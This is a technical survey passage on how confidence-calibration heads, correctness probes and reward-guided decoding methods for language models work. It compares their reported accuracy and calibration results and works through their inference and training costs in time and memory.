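Best-of-N needs only a correct ranking. Changing two candidates' scores from 0.90 to 0.75 and from 0.30 to 0.40 keeps their order, so best-of-N returns the same answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) stress in *Task-Aware Calibration* that calibration does not guarantee a better ranking. In their tests, calibration made errors easier to predict on some tasks and harder on others.

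Deciding whether to answer at all is different because it depends on whether the probability of being right exceeds a threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. (In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer gives a threshold of t.) In the high bin above, the predicted probability of 0.90 implies an average gain of 0.5 points per answer. But the true probability is 0.75, which gives an average loss of 0.25 points, so the system should abstain.

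Similar arithmetic applies to drawing another sample. Suppose a second attempt succeeds 60% of the time, regardless of the first result, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The second attempt then raises the chance of success by 0.6 · (1 − p), which is 0.06 at the predicted confidence and 0.15 at the true one. If an attempt justifies its compute only when it adds more than 0.10, the overconfident head makes the system stop too early. ZIP-RC relies on predictions of this kind to choose how many answers to continue.

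### The first self-knowledge head

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) described an early head of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their value head predicts P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, and they showed examples from a model with 52 billion parameters. The head has an output at every token, but they applied the training loss only at the last token of the input and read the score there. They considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage instead, but early experiments brought no major gains.

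P(IK) depends on both the question and the model, since different models know different things. A system can use it to help decide whether to attempt a question, but not to choose among several answers to that question, because they all share one score. To judge individual answers, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates improved when the model could first consider many of its own samples.

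### ActCab, a linear head trained for calibration

Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, train a head that scores individual answers. ActCab averages the last layer's hidden states over an answer's tokens and computes

confidence = σ(w · h̄ + b),

where h̄ is the average. For Llama 2 7B this takes 4,097 parameters. The training data are four sampled answers per question, which Liu and colleagues label right or wrong by text overlap with reference answers and by GPT-4's judgement.

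Liu and colleagues then replace these labels with softer ones. They divide the training set into several parts and, for each part, train a temporary classifier on all the others. Each classifier predicts confidences for the part it hasn't seen. They sort the answers into ten bins by predicted confidence and relabel each answer with the share of correct answers in its bin. If an answer gets a prediction of 0.83 and 70% of the answers between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, its label becomes 0.7, whether it was right or wrong.

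With unlimited data, right-or-wrong labels would lead to the same probabilities as soft labels, because squared error is lowest at the true frequency. But the training sets have only 397 to 2,000 questions, and a head with 4,096 weights can easily fit noise in the labels. Soft labels lowered the average ECE by about a third, from 0.080 to 0.054, but lowered the Brier score only from 0.177 to 0.172. This is expected because a right and a wrong answer in the same bin get the same soft label, which can't teach the head to tell them apart.

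The tests used Llama 2 7B and five collections of factual questions: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and WikiQA. These are the averages:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.462 | 0.443 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.125 | 0.216 |
| Average token probability | 0.118 | 0.206 |
| LitCab, a trained correction to the logits | 0.089 | 0.199 |
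| ActCab | 0.054 | 0.172 |

The lead in ECE is fairly broad, but about four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score over LitCab comes from WikiQA, which has only 293 test questions. LitCab's Brier score was slightly better on Natural Questions and SciQ. Liu and colleagues also trained a new head for each dataset, so these results are for questions similar to those each head was trained on.

### CoDec, decoding guided by confidence

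ActCab on its own leaves the answer unchanged. CoDec, from the same paper, uses its confidence to choose tokens. At each step it takes the seven most probable tokens, runs the base model on each extended text, and applies the head to the new token's hidden state. It then picks the token with the highest

score(z) = 0.3 · p(z | s) + 0.7 · C(s + z),

where p is the base probability and C the predicted confidence.

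This rule adds the two quantities, while the tilted distribution multiplies the base probability by a function of the reward. The base model's preferences therefore have less influence. A token with a probability of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.50 scores 0.62, but one with a probability of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.90 scores 0.64 and ranks higher. A confidence lead of 0.43 is enough to outweigh any difference in probability, so only the shortlist of seven excludes very unlikely tokens.

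The confidence is also an imperfect prefix value, because the head learned from averages over finished answers and now scores a single token in an unfinished one. As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues score the completed answer with ActCab in the usual way and keep it only if its confidence is higher than the ordinary greedy answer's.

The table shows scores with greedy decoding first, then with CoDec. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for TruthfulQA, where the score is the share of truthful replies multiplied by the share that give an answer.

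| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 27.5 → 41.1 | 28.6 → 39.9 | 25.0 → 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | 32.8 → 35.0 | 39.0 → 39.6 | 38.4 → 38.7 |
| SciQ | 64.8 → 63.9 | 70.5 → 71.1 | 72.6 → 72.5 |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 → 69.9 | 76.8 → 75.8 | 73.7 → 74.5 |
| WikiQA | 23.1 → 23.1 | 30.0 → 29.6 | 25.9 → 26.3 |

The large gains are all on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Asked which subjects Einstein failed at school, the model answered "math and physics" with greedy decoding, but with CoDec it answered that there is no evidence he failed any. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has seen the correct facts and only needs steering towards them, but that steering can't supply missing scientific knowledge.

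Some of the improvement can come from refusals, which count as truthful. A second TruthfulQA test used correct and incorrect answers written by people as training data. Llama 2 7B's share of truthful responses rose from 42% to 77%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 91% to 73%. Refusals could account for up to 19 points of this 35-point gain. In the main test, the share of questions answered fell by only about 3 points, so most of that gain must come from better answers.

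Liu and colleagues also used ActCab to pick the best of four sampled answers. With Llama 2 7B, this was less accurate than greedy decoding on four of the five datasets, and on WikiQA accuracy fell from 23.1% to 11.2%. This may be partly because sampled answers are often worse than greedy ones, but ActCab's good calibration was not enough to make up the difference.

### Stopping once the answer looks correct

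Reasoning models write long solutions and often keep checking after they have found the right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a probe to estimate how likely each intermediate answer is to be correct. The probe is a small predictor that reads the model's hidden states without changing the model. Its estimates were well calibrated, and stopping when the estimate was high enough saved 24% of the tokens without reducing performance. The hidden states also contained information about whether an answer was correct before the model had finished writing it.

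In the version that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes, a small network takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of a reasoning step and predicts a probability. Generation stops if that probability passes a threshold. Stopping early leaves the existing text unchanged but can change the final answer, because the model might have revised it later, for better or worse.

A probe can also predict the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict which option the model will finally choose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and returns the probe's prediction once the probe reaches 95% confidence. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. At that rate, a model with 90% accuracy would drop to about 87%.

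Output probabilities can serve the same purpose without a probe. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites HALT-CoT, which stops reasoning when the model's distribution over answers is concentrated enough. It saved 15% to 30% of the tokens on school mathematics problems, with accuracy within about 0.4 points of the full solutions. Zhang and colleagues reported a saving in the same range, but on different tests. Hidden states may still be worth reading because they could reveal a likely failure before the answer has settled, early enough to try another approach.

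A stopping rule based on predicted correctness can run too long when a model is stuck on a wrong answer. The answer should get a low probability of being correct, so the rule would let the model continue to the end. Thought Calibration, a method that *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes, therefore includes a linear probe that instead predicts whether the current answer will match the final one. If it will, further reasoning is wasted even when the answer is wrong. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) handles hopeless cases by letting the procedure abstain and pass the problem to a fallback.

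Repeated checks also give a wrong solution more chances to pass the threshold. If it had a 2% chance of passing at each of 20 independent checks, it would pass at least once 33% of the time. Neighbouring checks are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a probe that is calibrated at each check can still be overconfident when the procedure stops. Thought Calibration reduces this risk by averaging its predictions over several steps. The confidence probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reads the hidden states from all steps so far. If its output were the exact probability of success given that whole history, it would remain calibrated whenever the procedure stopped.

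The threshold needs separate tuning for each model. *TERMINATOR* found that Qwen3 models required lower thresholds than Ministral models because the probes consistently gave Qwen3 models lower scores. A reasoning model's own confidence is a risky substitute for the probe scores. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when their answers are wrong, and that their overconfidence grows as the reasoning gets longer.

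### CORAL changes the chosen answer

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a correctness probe to choose among the options of a multiple-choice question. The base model reads the question with each option in turn, and the probe reads the average hidden state over the option's tokens at one layer. It predicts the residual

r_j = y_j − p_j,

where p_j is the base model's probability for option j and y_j is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. CORAL shifts the predicted residuals so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, sets any negative results to zero and rescales. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the predicted residuals are −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The chosen answer changes from the first option to the second, and the confidence changes with it.

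Miao and colleagues call this steering and speak of activation shifts, but their formula corrects only the output probabilities and does not change the hidden states. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models. They trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions and another on 10,000 questions from RACE and CommonsenseQA. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the correction. The last two datasets were not used in training.

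| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 |
| RACE | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 |
| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 |

ECE fell by about half on average, and by more for Mistral on MMLU, where it dropped from 18.5% to 3.3%. On RACE, Mistral was already well calibrated, and its ECE barely changed (3.2% to 3.1%) while its accuracy rose by 13.5 points.

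The probe probably does more than detect correctness in general, because its accuracy gains vary so much between datasets. Part of the gain may come from correcting for an option's length and wording, which also affect the probability a model gives it. The probe's design seems to matter little. Miao and colleagues used a network with four hidden layers, but found that smaller networks did slightly worse than a linear probe. The method needs a fixed list of options, so these results don't show whether it would work for free-form answers.

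### Changing only the stated confidence

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, change the model's internal computation, but only after it has written its answer. The model solves a mathematics problem and then has to write "yes" or "no" to say whether it is confident. Qwen3 4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

Between the answer and this verdict is a short stretch of fixed text. A linear probe reads a hidden state there, at layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, and estimates p, the probability that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method adjusts the attention heads in the next four layers. (An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information between tokens, not a prediction head like the others discussed here.) It multiplies each attention head's output by

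1 + p · (g − 1),

where g is a learned coefficient. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the output shrinks to 36% of its original size. If p is below 0.5, nothing changes. Li and colleagues train the coefficients to turn "yes" into "no" after wrong answers while keeping most of the original preference for "yes" after right ones.

They tested this on 5,000 problems, intervening either at the last token before the verdict or at the five tokens before that one:

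| Model and intervention | ECE | Wrong answers, "yes" changed to "no" | Right answers, "yes" changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | 21.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B, last token | 11.7% | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, five earlier tokens | 9.2% | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 26.3% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 16.9% | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 23.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% |

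Suppose Qwen3 4B marks 100 answers "yes" and 78 of them are right. Intervening at the last token would leave about 70 right answers and 4 wrong ones marked "yes", so 95% would be right. With the earlier tokens, about 74 right and 8 wrong answers would remain, so 90% would be right. Intervening at the last token suits a system in which trusting a wrong answer does serious harm, even though it gives a higher ECE.

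The method also improves the ranking of answers by confidence. For Qwen3 4B with the last-token version, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 66.5% to 90.3%. The number of problems solved stays the same because the answer is already fixed.

Li and colleagues compared their method with adding a fixed vector to the hidden state, but the vector changed almost no verdicts. They did not compare their method with the simplest alternative, ignoring the model's verdict and reporting the probe's probability. Rescaling attention heads is useful if the model's own output has to include a sensible confidence, but a system with access to the probe's output may not need it.

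### Calibrators outside the model

A separate calibrator estimates confidence from what the base model writes. APRICOT, for example, trains a second language model to predict confidence from the question and answer text alone. This works even when a provider gives no access to hidden states or logits, but the calibrator misses any sign of uncertainty that the base model computes but doesn't show in its text. A text-only calibrator can also be much simpler than a language model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the strongest text-only baseline for detecting failures is a classifier with eleven features, including how often the solution backtracks and where the final answer appears.

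*Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "calibration model" for a three-layer network trained on non-toxic text. The method mixes this network's hidden state into the final hidden state of a Llama 2 7B model, with a weight of 0.1, to make the output less toxic. The term can be misleading because the network doesn't estimate the probability that an answer is correct.

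Tomov and colleagues sample 20 answers, sort them into categories such as ratings from 0 to 4, and record the share in each. A small function, fitted to labelled examples, turns these shares into calibrated probabilities, and the procedure returns the category with the lowest expected loss. The calibrator uses no hidden states or second language model. They prove that, if the calibration is exact, no other rule based only on the shares has a lower average loss.

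Suppose 60% of the sampled ratings are 4 and 40% are 2. If the loss is the distance from the true rating, and we treat these shares as probabilities, the best choice is 4. But if the true rating in such cases is 4 only 30% of the time, 3 40% of the time and 2 the other 30%, the best choice is 3. Tomov and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated the correctness of other models' answers, and after calibration the procedure never returned a 4.

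On a test of rating how similar two sentences are, calibration reduced Qwen3 30B's average error from 1.18 to 0.67 points. It also raised the model's accuracy on MMLU from 78% to 88%. This is surprising because the categories in MMLU are the letters of the four options, so the function can correct only general patterns, such as choosing one letter too often.

Calibration can also show that a model shouldn't answer at all. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost a third of a point, so answering was worthwhile only when the probability of being correct was above 0.25. For three of the four models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the calibrated probability never reached that threshold. The calibrated decision rule therefore abstained on every question and scored zero, while the same rule without calibration lost 0.18 to 0.20 points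 per question.

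## What does each approach cost in time and memory?

Steering uses more memory when it adds weights, and takes more time when generation has to wait for a score. The same reward model can add a little time or a lot, depending on whether it scores a finished answer once or scores candidates at every token.

### Memory and computation for an 8-billion-parameter model

A base model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its 8 billion weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The model also keeps a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so far, so that it can generate the next token without reprocessing the text. The cache grows by 128 KiB per token, or about 0.5 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens.

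The table shows the time and memory each design adds, based on the author's calculations rather than measurements. A "pass" means processing one new token with the earlier text already cached, and k is the number of candidate tokens at each step.

| Design | Added weights | Added cache per token | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B guide with one output, used at every token | 16 GB | 128 KiB | k guide passes per token |
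| Separate 8B guide, vocabulary-wide | 16 GB | 128 KiB | 1 guide pass per token |
| Separate 8B reward model, used on finished answers | 16 GB | none kept | 1 parallel reading of each answer |
| Vocabulary-wide head | 1.05 GB | none | about 7% of a base-model pass per token |
| Single-output head, used at every token | 8 KB | none kept | k − 1 extra base-model passes per token |
| Single-output head, used on finished answers | 8 KB | none | about 4,100 multiplications per answer |
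| SWIFT head, which reads all layers | 0.5 MB | none | about 270,000 multiplications per token |
| Logits of reserved tokens, as in ZIP-RC | none | none | none |

The second cache matters on a busy server. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the base model alone leaves 64 GB for cached text, which is enough for 122 texts of 4,000 tokens. With a separate 8-billion-parameter guide, which takes another 16 GB and caches every text a second time, only 45 texts fit. With a vocabulary-wide head, 120 fit. (Other working data would lower all three numbers.)

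Arora and colleagues point out that a second vocabulary-wide head needs no more computation than the language-model head, and that this amount is often negligible in a large model. The extra computation isn't negligible in a small model. For example, in a 1.2-billion-parameter model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers and the same vocabulary, the second head adds 263 million parameters, more than a fifth of the model's size.

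SWIFT's memory use depends on whether the program stores the hidden states for the whole answer. The hidden states from all layers take up about 270 KB per token, twice as much as the key-value cache. But the score is a ratio of two sums, so the program can update both sums after each token and discard the hidden states.

### Why one score at the end is quicker than one per token

To write a single token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 16 GB, and the GPU can read 2 TB per second and carry out 200 trillion operations per second. Reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token, about 16 billion operations, takes only 0.08 milliseconds, so the GPU spends almost all of its time waiting for data.

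A reward model that scores a finished answer of 500 tokens can process all the tokens together, so it reads its weights once, and the arithmetic takes about 40 milliseconds. A guide that runs at every token does the same arithmetic but reads its weights 500 times, which takes 4 seconds.

This hundredfold difference is in waiting time. The difference in GPU time per answer is much smaller when a server handles many requests at once. With 64 answers in progress, each read of the weights serves all of them, so the token-by-token guide uses about 63 milliseconds of GPU time per answer, although each user still waits the extra 4 seconds.

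Scoring several candidates adds work, especially without a cache. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the answer has 100, and the procedure scores 10 candidates at each step. A single-output guide that rereads the whole text for each candidate processes 250,500 tokens. If it caches the prefix, it processes 1,200. A vocabulary-wide guide with a cache processes 300, the same as a reward model that reads the prompt and finished answer once.

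Caching requires a guide that processes text from left to right, so that a new token doesn't change the results for earlier ones. Caching is also much simpler if the guide and the base model divide text into the same tokens.

### Measured times with a built-in head

Arora and colleagues timed DIRECTOR on the 400-million-parameter dialogue model, along with the competing methods and their separate 300-million-parameter guide.

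| Method | Safety test, seconds per example | Contradiction test, seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.228 | 0.195 |
| Reranker | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.316 | 0.190 |
| DIRECTOR with a frozen backbone | 0.523 | 0.238 |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 3.726 | 7.561 |

The reranker and FUDGE use guides of the same size. The reranker, which scores only finished candidates, added 8% to the base model's time in the safety test. FUDGE, which scores ten candidates at every step, took almost nine times as long as the base model in that test and 38 times as long in the other test.

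DIRECTOR was 39% slower than the base model in one test and 3% faster in the other. The head can't have caused both results, because it does the same amount of work per token in each test. Freezing the backbone during training doesn't change the work per token either, yet the frozen version took 0.523 seconds and the ordinary one took 0.316. Differences in reply length or in the machine's load probably caused much of this variation. The timings are precise enough to distinguish DIRECTOR's speed from FUDGE's, but not to measure how much time the head adds.

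### Measured times with a separate guide

FaRMA is a separate guide, but like DIRECTOR it scores the whole vocabulary at once. Rashid and colleagues used it to summarise Reddit posts, with Llama-3.2-1B as both the base model and the starting point for the guide, on A40 and A100 GPUs. Generation took 2.99 seconds per summary on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided decoding. They also counted how often each method ran the two models. Dividing total time by the number of calls gives the last column:

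| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Reward-model calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | not reported | 0 | 2 | – |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 28 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 30 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 26 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 29 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 29 |

Every method took between 26 and 30 milliseconds per call, so the number of calls explains nearly all of the difference in speed. The similar call times also suggest that the older methods gained little from processing their ten candidates together, and a more efficient implementation could have narrowed FaRMA's lead considerably. The Controlled Decoding baseline here is also slower than it needs to be, because the prefix scorer that Mudgal and colleagues designed scores the whole vocabulary at once and would need only one call per token.

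FaRMA took about two and a half times as long as the unsteered model. This is close to the expected slowdown, since a guide of the same size as the model doubles the number of calls. With Zephyr-7B, generating 50 answers took 5 minutes without steering, 11 with FaRMA and 48 with ARGS.

Rashid and colleagues left best-of-N out of the comparison because CARDS had earlier achieved a higher reward with less computation. But a GPU can generate several answers in parallel, and the reward model needs to score each only once. For a user who cares mainly about waiting time, best-of-N could be a stronger competitor than any of the older methods in the table.

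### Packing candidates into one call

A single-output guide can avoid separate calls by scoring all candidates together. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, do this with LenVM, a guide that predicts how much of an answer remains. It is a small language model with a single-output head. Its training target at each token is

G = −(1 − γ^l),

where l is the number of tokens still to come and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.997, the target is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. The targets come directly from the lengths of sampled answers, so training needs no human labels. During generation, the procedure raises the probability of candidates from which LenVM predicts a shorter continuation, or picks the candidate whose predicted length is closest to a target.

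In the timing test, a 1.5-billion-parameter LenVM steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The program put all the candidates into one call, cached the prefix, and prevented the candidates from influencing one another. The call took 32.2 milliseconds for two candidates, 34.2 for three and 33.5 for five. The extra candidates therefore added little time, but Zhang and colleagues timed no more than five and warn against assuming the same for larger sets.

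Even so, generation took 4.55 times as long with LenVM running at every step as it did without steering. If the two measurements are comparable, an ordinary step took about 9 milliseconds and LenVM's call took 33, although LenVM is only about a fifth of the base model's size. Reading LenVM's weights would take 1.5 milliseconds on the GPU assumed above. Most of the delay must come from something else, probably starting each call and moving data between two programs, which a smaller guide would still require.

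Running the guide less often saves more time. Zhang and colleagues skip LenVM when the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is below 0.5. If they use natural logarithms, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 0.5. Below that threshold, the base model strongly favours one token, and a length score would rarely change the choice. With this rule, LenVM ran at 19.5% of the steps, and generation took 1.90 times as long as without steering. Based on the share of steps alone, it would have taken about 1.69 times as long. Some of the extra delay may come from updating the guide's cache after skipped tokens.

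### Does a shorter answer repay the cost of steering?

A guide that shortens answers saves time overall only if the reduction in length outweighs the extra time per token. With Qwen2.5-7B on 500 MATH problems, LenVM reduced the average answer from 637 tokens to 392 when it could choose among 15 candidates. If each token takes 1.90 times as long, the shorter answer still takes about 17% longer to generate. Accuracy also fell, from 55.8% to 50.7%.

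LenVM shortens answers with less loss of accuracy than simpler methods. At an average of about 200 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B solved 63% of problems with LenVM but only 6% with a hard limit, where every cut-off answer was counted as wrong. A fairer comparison is with a prompt that asks the model to stay within a budget. With Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt gave 81.0% accuracy at 198 tokens, and LenVM gave 86.3% at 192. On MATH, the prompt gave 39.7% at 333 tokens, and LenVM gave 47.5% at 317. But the prompt needs no second model, so LenVM's advantage is accuracy at a given length, not speed. LenVM could still help when length itself matters, for example when a reply has to fit a fixed space.

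### GPU time for scoring finished answers

*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the GPU time of best-of-N on MATH problems. As in DPO, the reward is the scaled log-ratio between a trained model and the reference model it started from. The same log-ratio for an unfinished answer gives its soft value, so training needs no labels for individual steps. The disadvantage is that both models have to process the answer.

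The table compares the A100 GPU time used by this scorer and by an ordinary reward model. Times are scaled so that writing the answers takes 100. All scoring models have 8 billion parameters.

| Base model | One reward model | Trained and reference model | Total with one | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 101 | 202 | 201 | 302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 142 | 171 | 242 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 22 | 111 | 122 |

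The figures for one reward model are the published totals minus 100. The paper gives lower figures (33.5, 29.4 and 9.1), but these don't fit its totals and appear to be shares of the two-model total.

When Yuan and colleagues used Mistral 7B, scoring an answer a single time took as much GPU time as writing it. DIRECTOR's reranker added only 8% in its timings, but the two results are compatible. A reward model can finish sooner than a base model of the same size while doing about as much arithmetic per token. Yuan and colleagues also wrote the answers with vLLM, a program designed for fast generation, and scored them with the more general Accelerate library. A faster scoring program might have reduced the GPU time for scoring relative to writing.

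Dropping the reference model halves the computation needed for scoring, and it barely lowered average accuracy in these tests. Accuracy over three base models and three values of N averaged 50.4% with the reference model and about 50.3% when Yuan and colleagues left it out of both training and scoring. The effect varied by base model, with best-of-64 accuracy falling from 28.8% to 25.6% for Mistral 7B but rising from 72.2% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The scorer was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, and the result may not hold for a scorer that starts from a less developed model.

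Steering by the log-ratio at every token makes this problem worse because two guides have to run before each token. Even a pair of small models can cause a noticeable delay.

### How much SWIFT can save

SWIFT removes nearly all of the time and computation needed to score an answer with a separate reward model. By simple arithmetic, its head needs about half a million operations per token, while a reward model with 7.5 billion parameters needs about 15 billion, nearly 30,000 times as many. Guo and colleagues measured the time and operations needed to score an answer, and their log-scale chart shows SWIFT lower by orders of magnitude on both.

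The saving for best-of-N as a whole is much smaller, because the base model still has to write all N answers. Based on measurements by Yuan and colleagues, eliminating the GPU time used by one reward model would cut total GPU time by half for Mistral 7B and by 42% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 10% for Llama 3.1 70B. The memory saving doesn't shrink in this way, because a server with a built-in head doesn't have to load the reward model.

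### Cheaper ways to use a separate guide

Using a smaller guide is the simplest way to save time. In the dialogue test with Pythia-2.8B, FaRMA took 5 minutes to generate 50 answers with a guide the same size as the base model, and 3 minutes with a guide half that size. The base model alone took 2 minutes, so halving the guide removed about two-thirds of the added time but also lowered the reward.

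Another option is to score longer pieces of text, as CARDS (cascade reward sampling) does. The base model writes a segment, the reward model scores it once, and the base model writes a new segment if the score is below a threshold. In the summarisation test, CARDS ran the reward model 33 times per summary, compared with 597 for ARGS, but ran the base model 305 times instead of 60. By these counts, CARDS is faster than ARGS if a reward-model call takes at least 0.44 times as long as a base-model call. It is faster than FaRMA only if a reward-model call takes at least about 12 times as long as a base-model call. Rashid and colleagues note that a higher threshold could improve the reward but would take much longer.

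Speculative Rejection reduces the cost of best-of-N by abandoning weak answers early. It starts with a large batch, scores the unfinished answers with a reward model and drops those with the lowest scores. This frees memory for the rest to continue. Suppose 64 answers would each run to 800 tokens, and the procedure drops half of those remaining after 100, 200 and 400 tokens:

| | Best-of-64 | With early rejection |
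|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 51,200 | 16,000 |
| Largest cache (8B model) | 6.7 GB | 0.84 GB |
| Steps until the last answer ends | 800 | 800 |

The procedure generates less than a third of the tokens and needs an eighth of the cache, but the user waits for the same number of steps. The savings depend on how well the reward model scores unfinished answers. Nikulkov found that standard reward models are close to chance at this. If the early scores contained no information, the eight surviving answers would be a random selection, and the result would be no better than best-of-8, which needs only 6,400 tokens.

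In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one parallel pass, using an acceptance rule that preserves the large model's output distribution. In reward-guided speculative decoding, the small model drafts a reasoning step and a reward model scores it. If the score is too low, the large model writes that step instead.

Suppose the small model has 1 billion parameters, the other two have 8 billion each, and a step has 50 tokens. On the GPU assumed above, drafting and scoring a step takes about 58 milliseconds, and the large model takes 400 milliseconds to write one. If the large model rewrites 30% of the steps, the average is about 180 milliseconds per step, less than half the time of the large model alone. The system needs 34 GB for weights instead of 16 GB, and it no longer preserves the large model's distribution, since it can keep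 drafts that the large model would rarely write.

A cascade can also combine a built-in head with a separate reward model. For example, SWIFT could rank 64 answers and pass the top eight to an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, total GPU time would fall from 171 to about 109 on the scale above. Guo and colleagues combined the two kinds of score but applied both scorers to every answer, so they did not test this saving. The cascade would lose any correct answer that SWIFT ranked below eighth.

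### Costs outside the head

Using a small head can still require much more computation in the base model. CoDec runs the base model on seven candidates per step and on the greedy answer used in the final comparison, so the model processes about eight times as many tokens as in greedy decoding. Packing the seven candidates into one call would limit the added delay, as it did for LenVM, but would not reduce the total computation.

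Preparing the reward can also take work. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replace an ordinary reward with a fixed high reward for answers above a threshold and zero for answers below it. This counteracts a base model that strongly prefers answers the user dislikes. They describe the overhead as minimal. But the best threshold differs between prompts, and their method estimates it from a set of answers sampled from the base model and scored by the reward model. Best-of-N already produces such a set, so the estimate adds almost no computation. A method that writes only one answer would have to sample extra ones for each new prompt, or do so in advance.

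Heads that read hidden states also need access to them, but programs that serve language models usually return only tokens and perhaps some log-probabilities. Developers therefore have to run the head inside the program or modify it to return the hidden states. Even ZIP-RC, which uses only logits, needs custom code to read the reserved tokens' logits and exclude those tokens before sampling. If hidden states aren't available during generation, the base model can process the finished answer again in one parallel pass. This takes about as much computation as running a reward model of the same size, but doesn't need another 16 GB of weights.

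### The cost of training

ZIP-RC's "zero overhead" refers to generation. To train it, Manvi and colleagues needed about 100,000 labelled solutions and had to fine-tune the whole model. In a common training setup, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, which is 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. The penalty that preserves the model's next-token predictions also requires the original model's outputs, so developers have to store those outputs or keep a frozen copy of the model in memory. Training only a linear head on a frozen backbone takes little memory beyond the base model, and if the hidden states are already on disk, the base model doesn't need to be loaded.

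Generating 100,000 solutions takes about as much computation as answering 100,000 requests of similar length. A service with millions of users would quickly make up for this if the predictor saved even a small share of its computation. A research group that changes its base model every few weeks would have to generate the solutions again each time.

A SWIFT head needs less training data than a general reward model, but each combination of language model and dataset needs its own head. Guo and colleagues trained each head on 48,000 answers, which comes to about 860,000 answers for the 18 heads that cover three language models and six datasets. The general reward models they compared SWIFT with each needed between 160,000 and 1.5 million answers, but a single one can score text from any of the three language models.

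Step labels also take a lot of computation to produce, and some designs don't need them. In the standard automatic method, the base model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and the step's label depends on how many reach the right answer. A solution with ten steps and eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting data and training a scorer this way takes about 39 times as much computation as training their two-model scorer on right-or-wrong labels. For a developer who scores relatively few answers, this saving can easily outweigh the extra time and memory the reference model requires.

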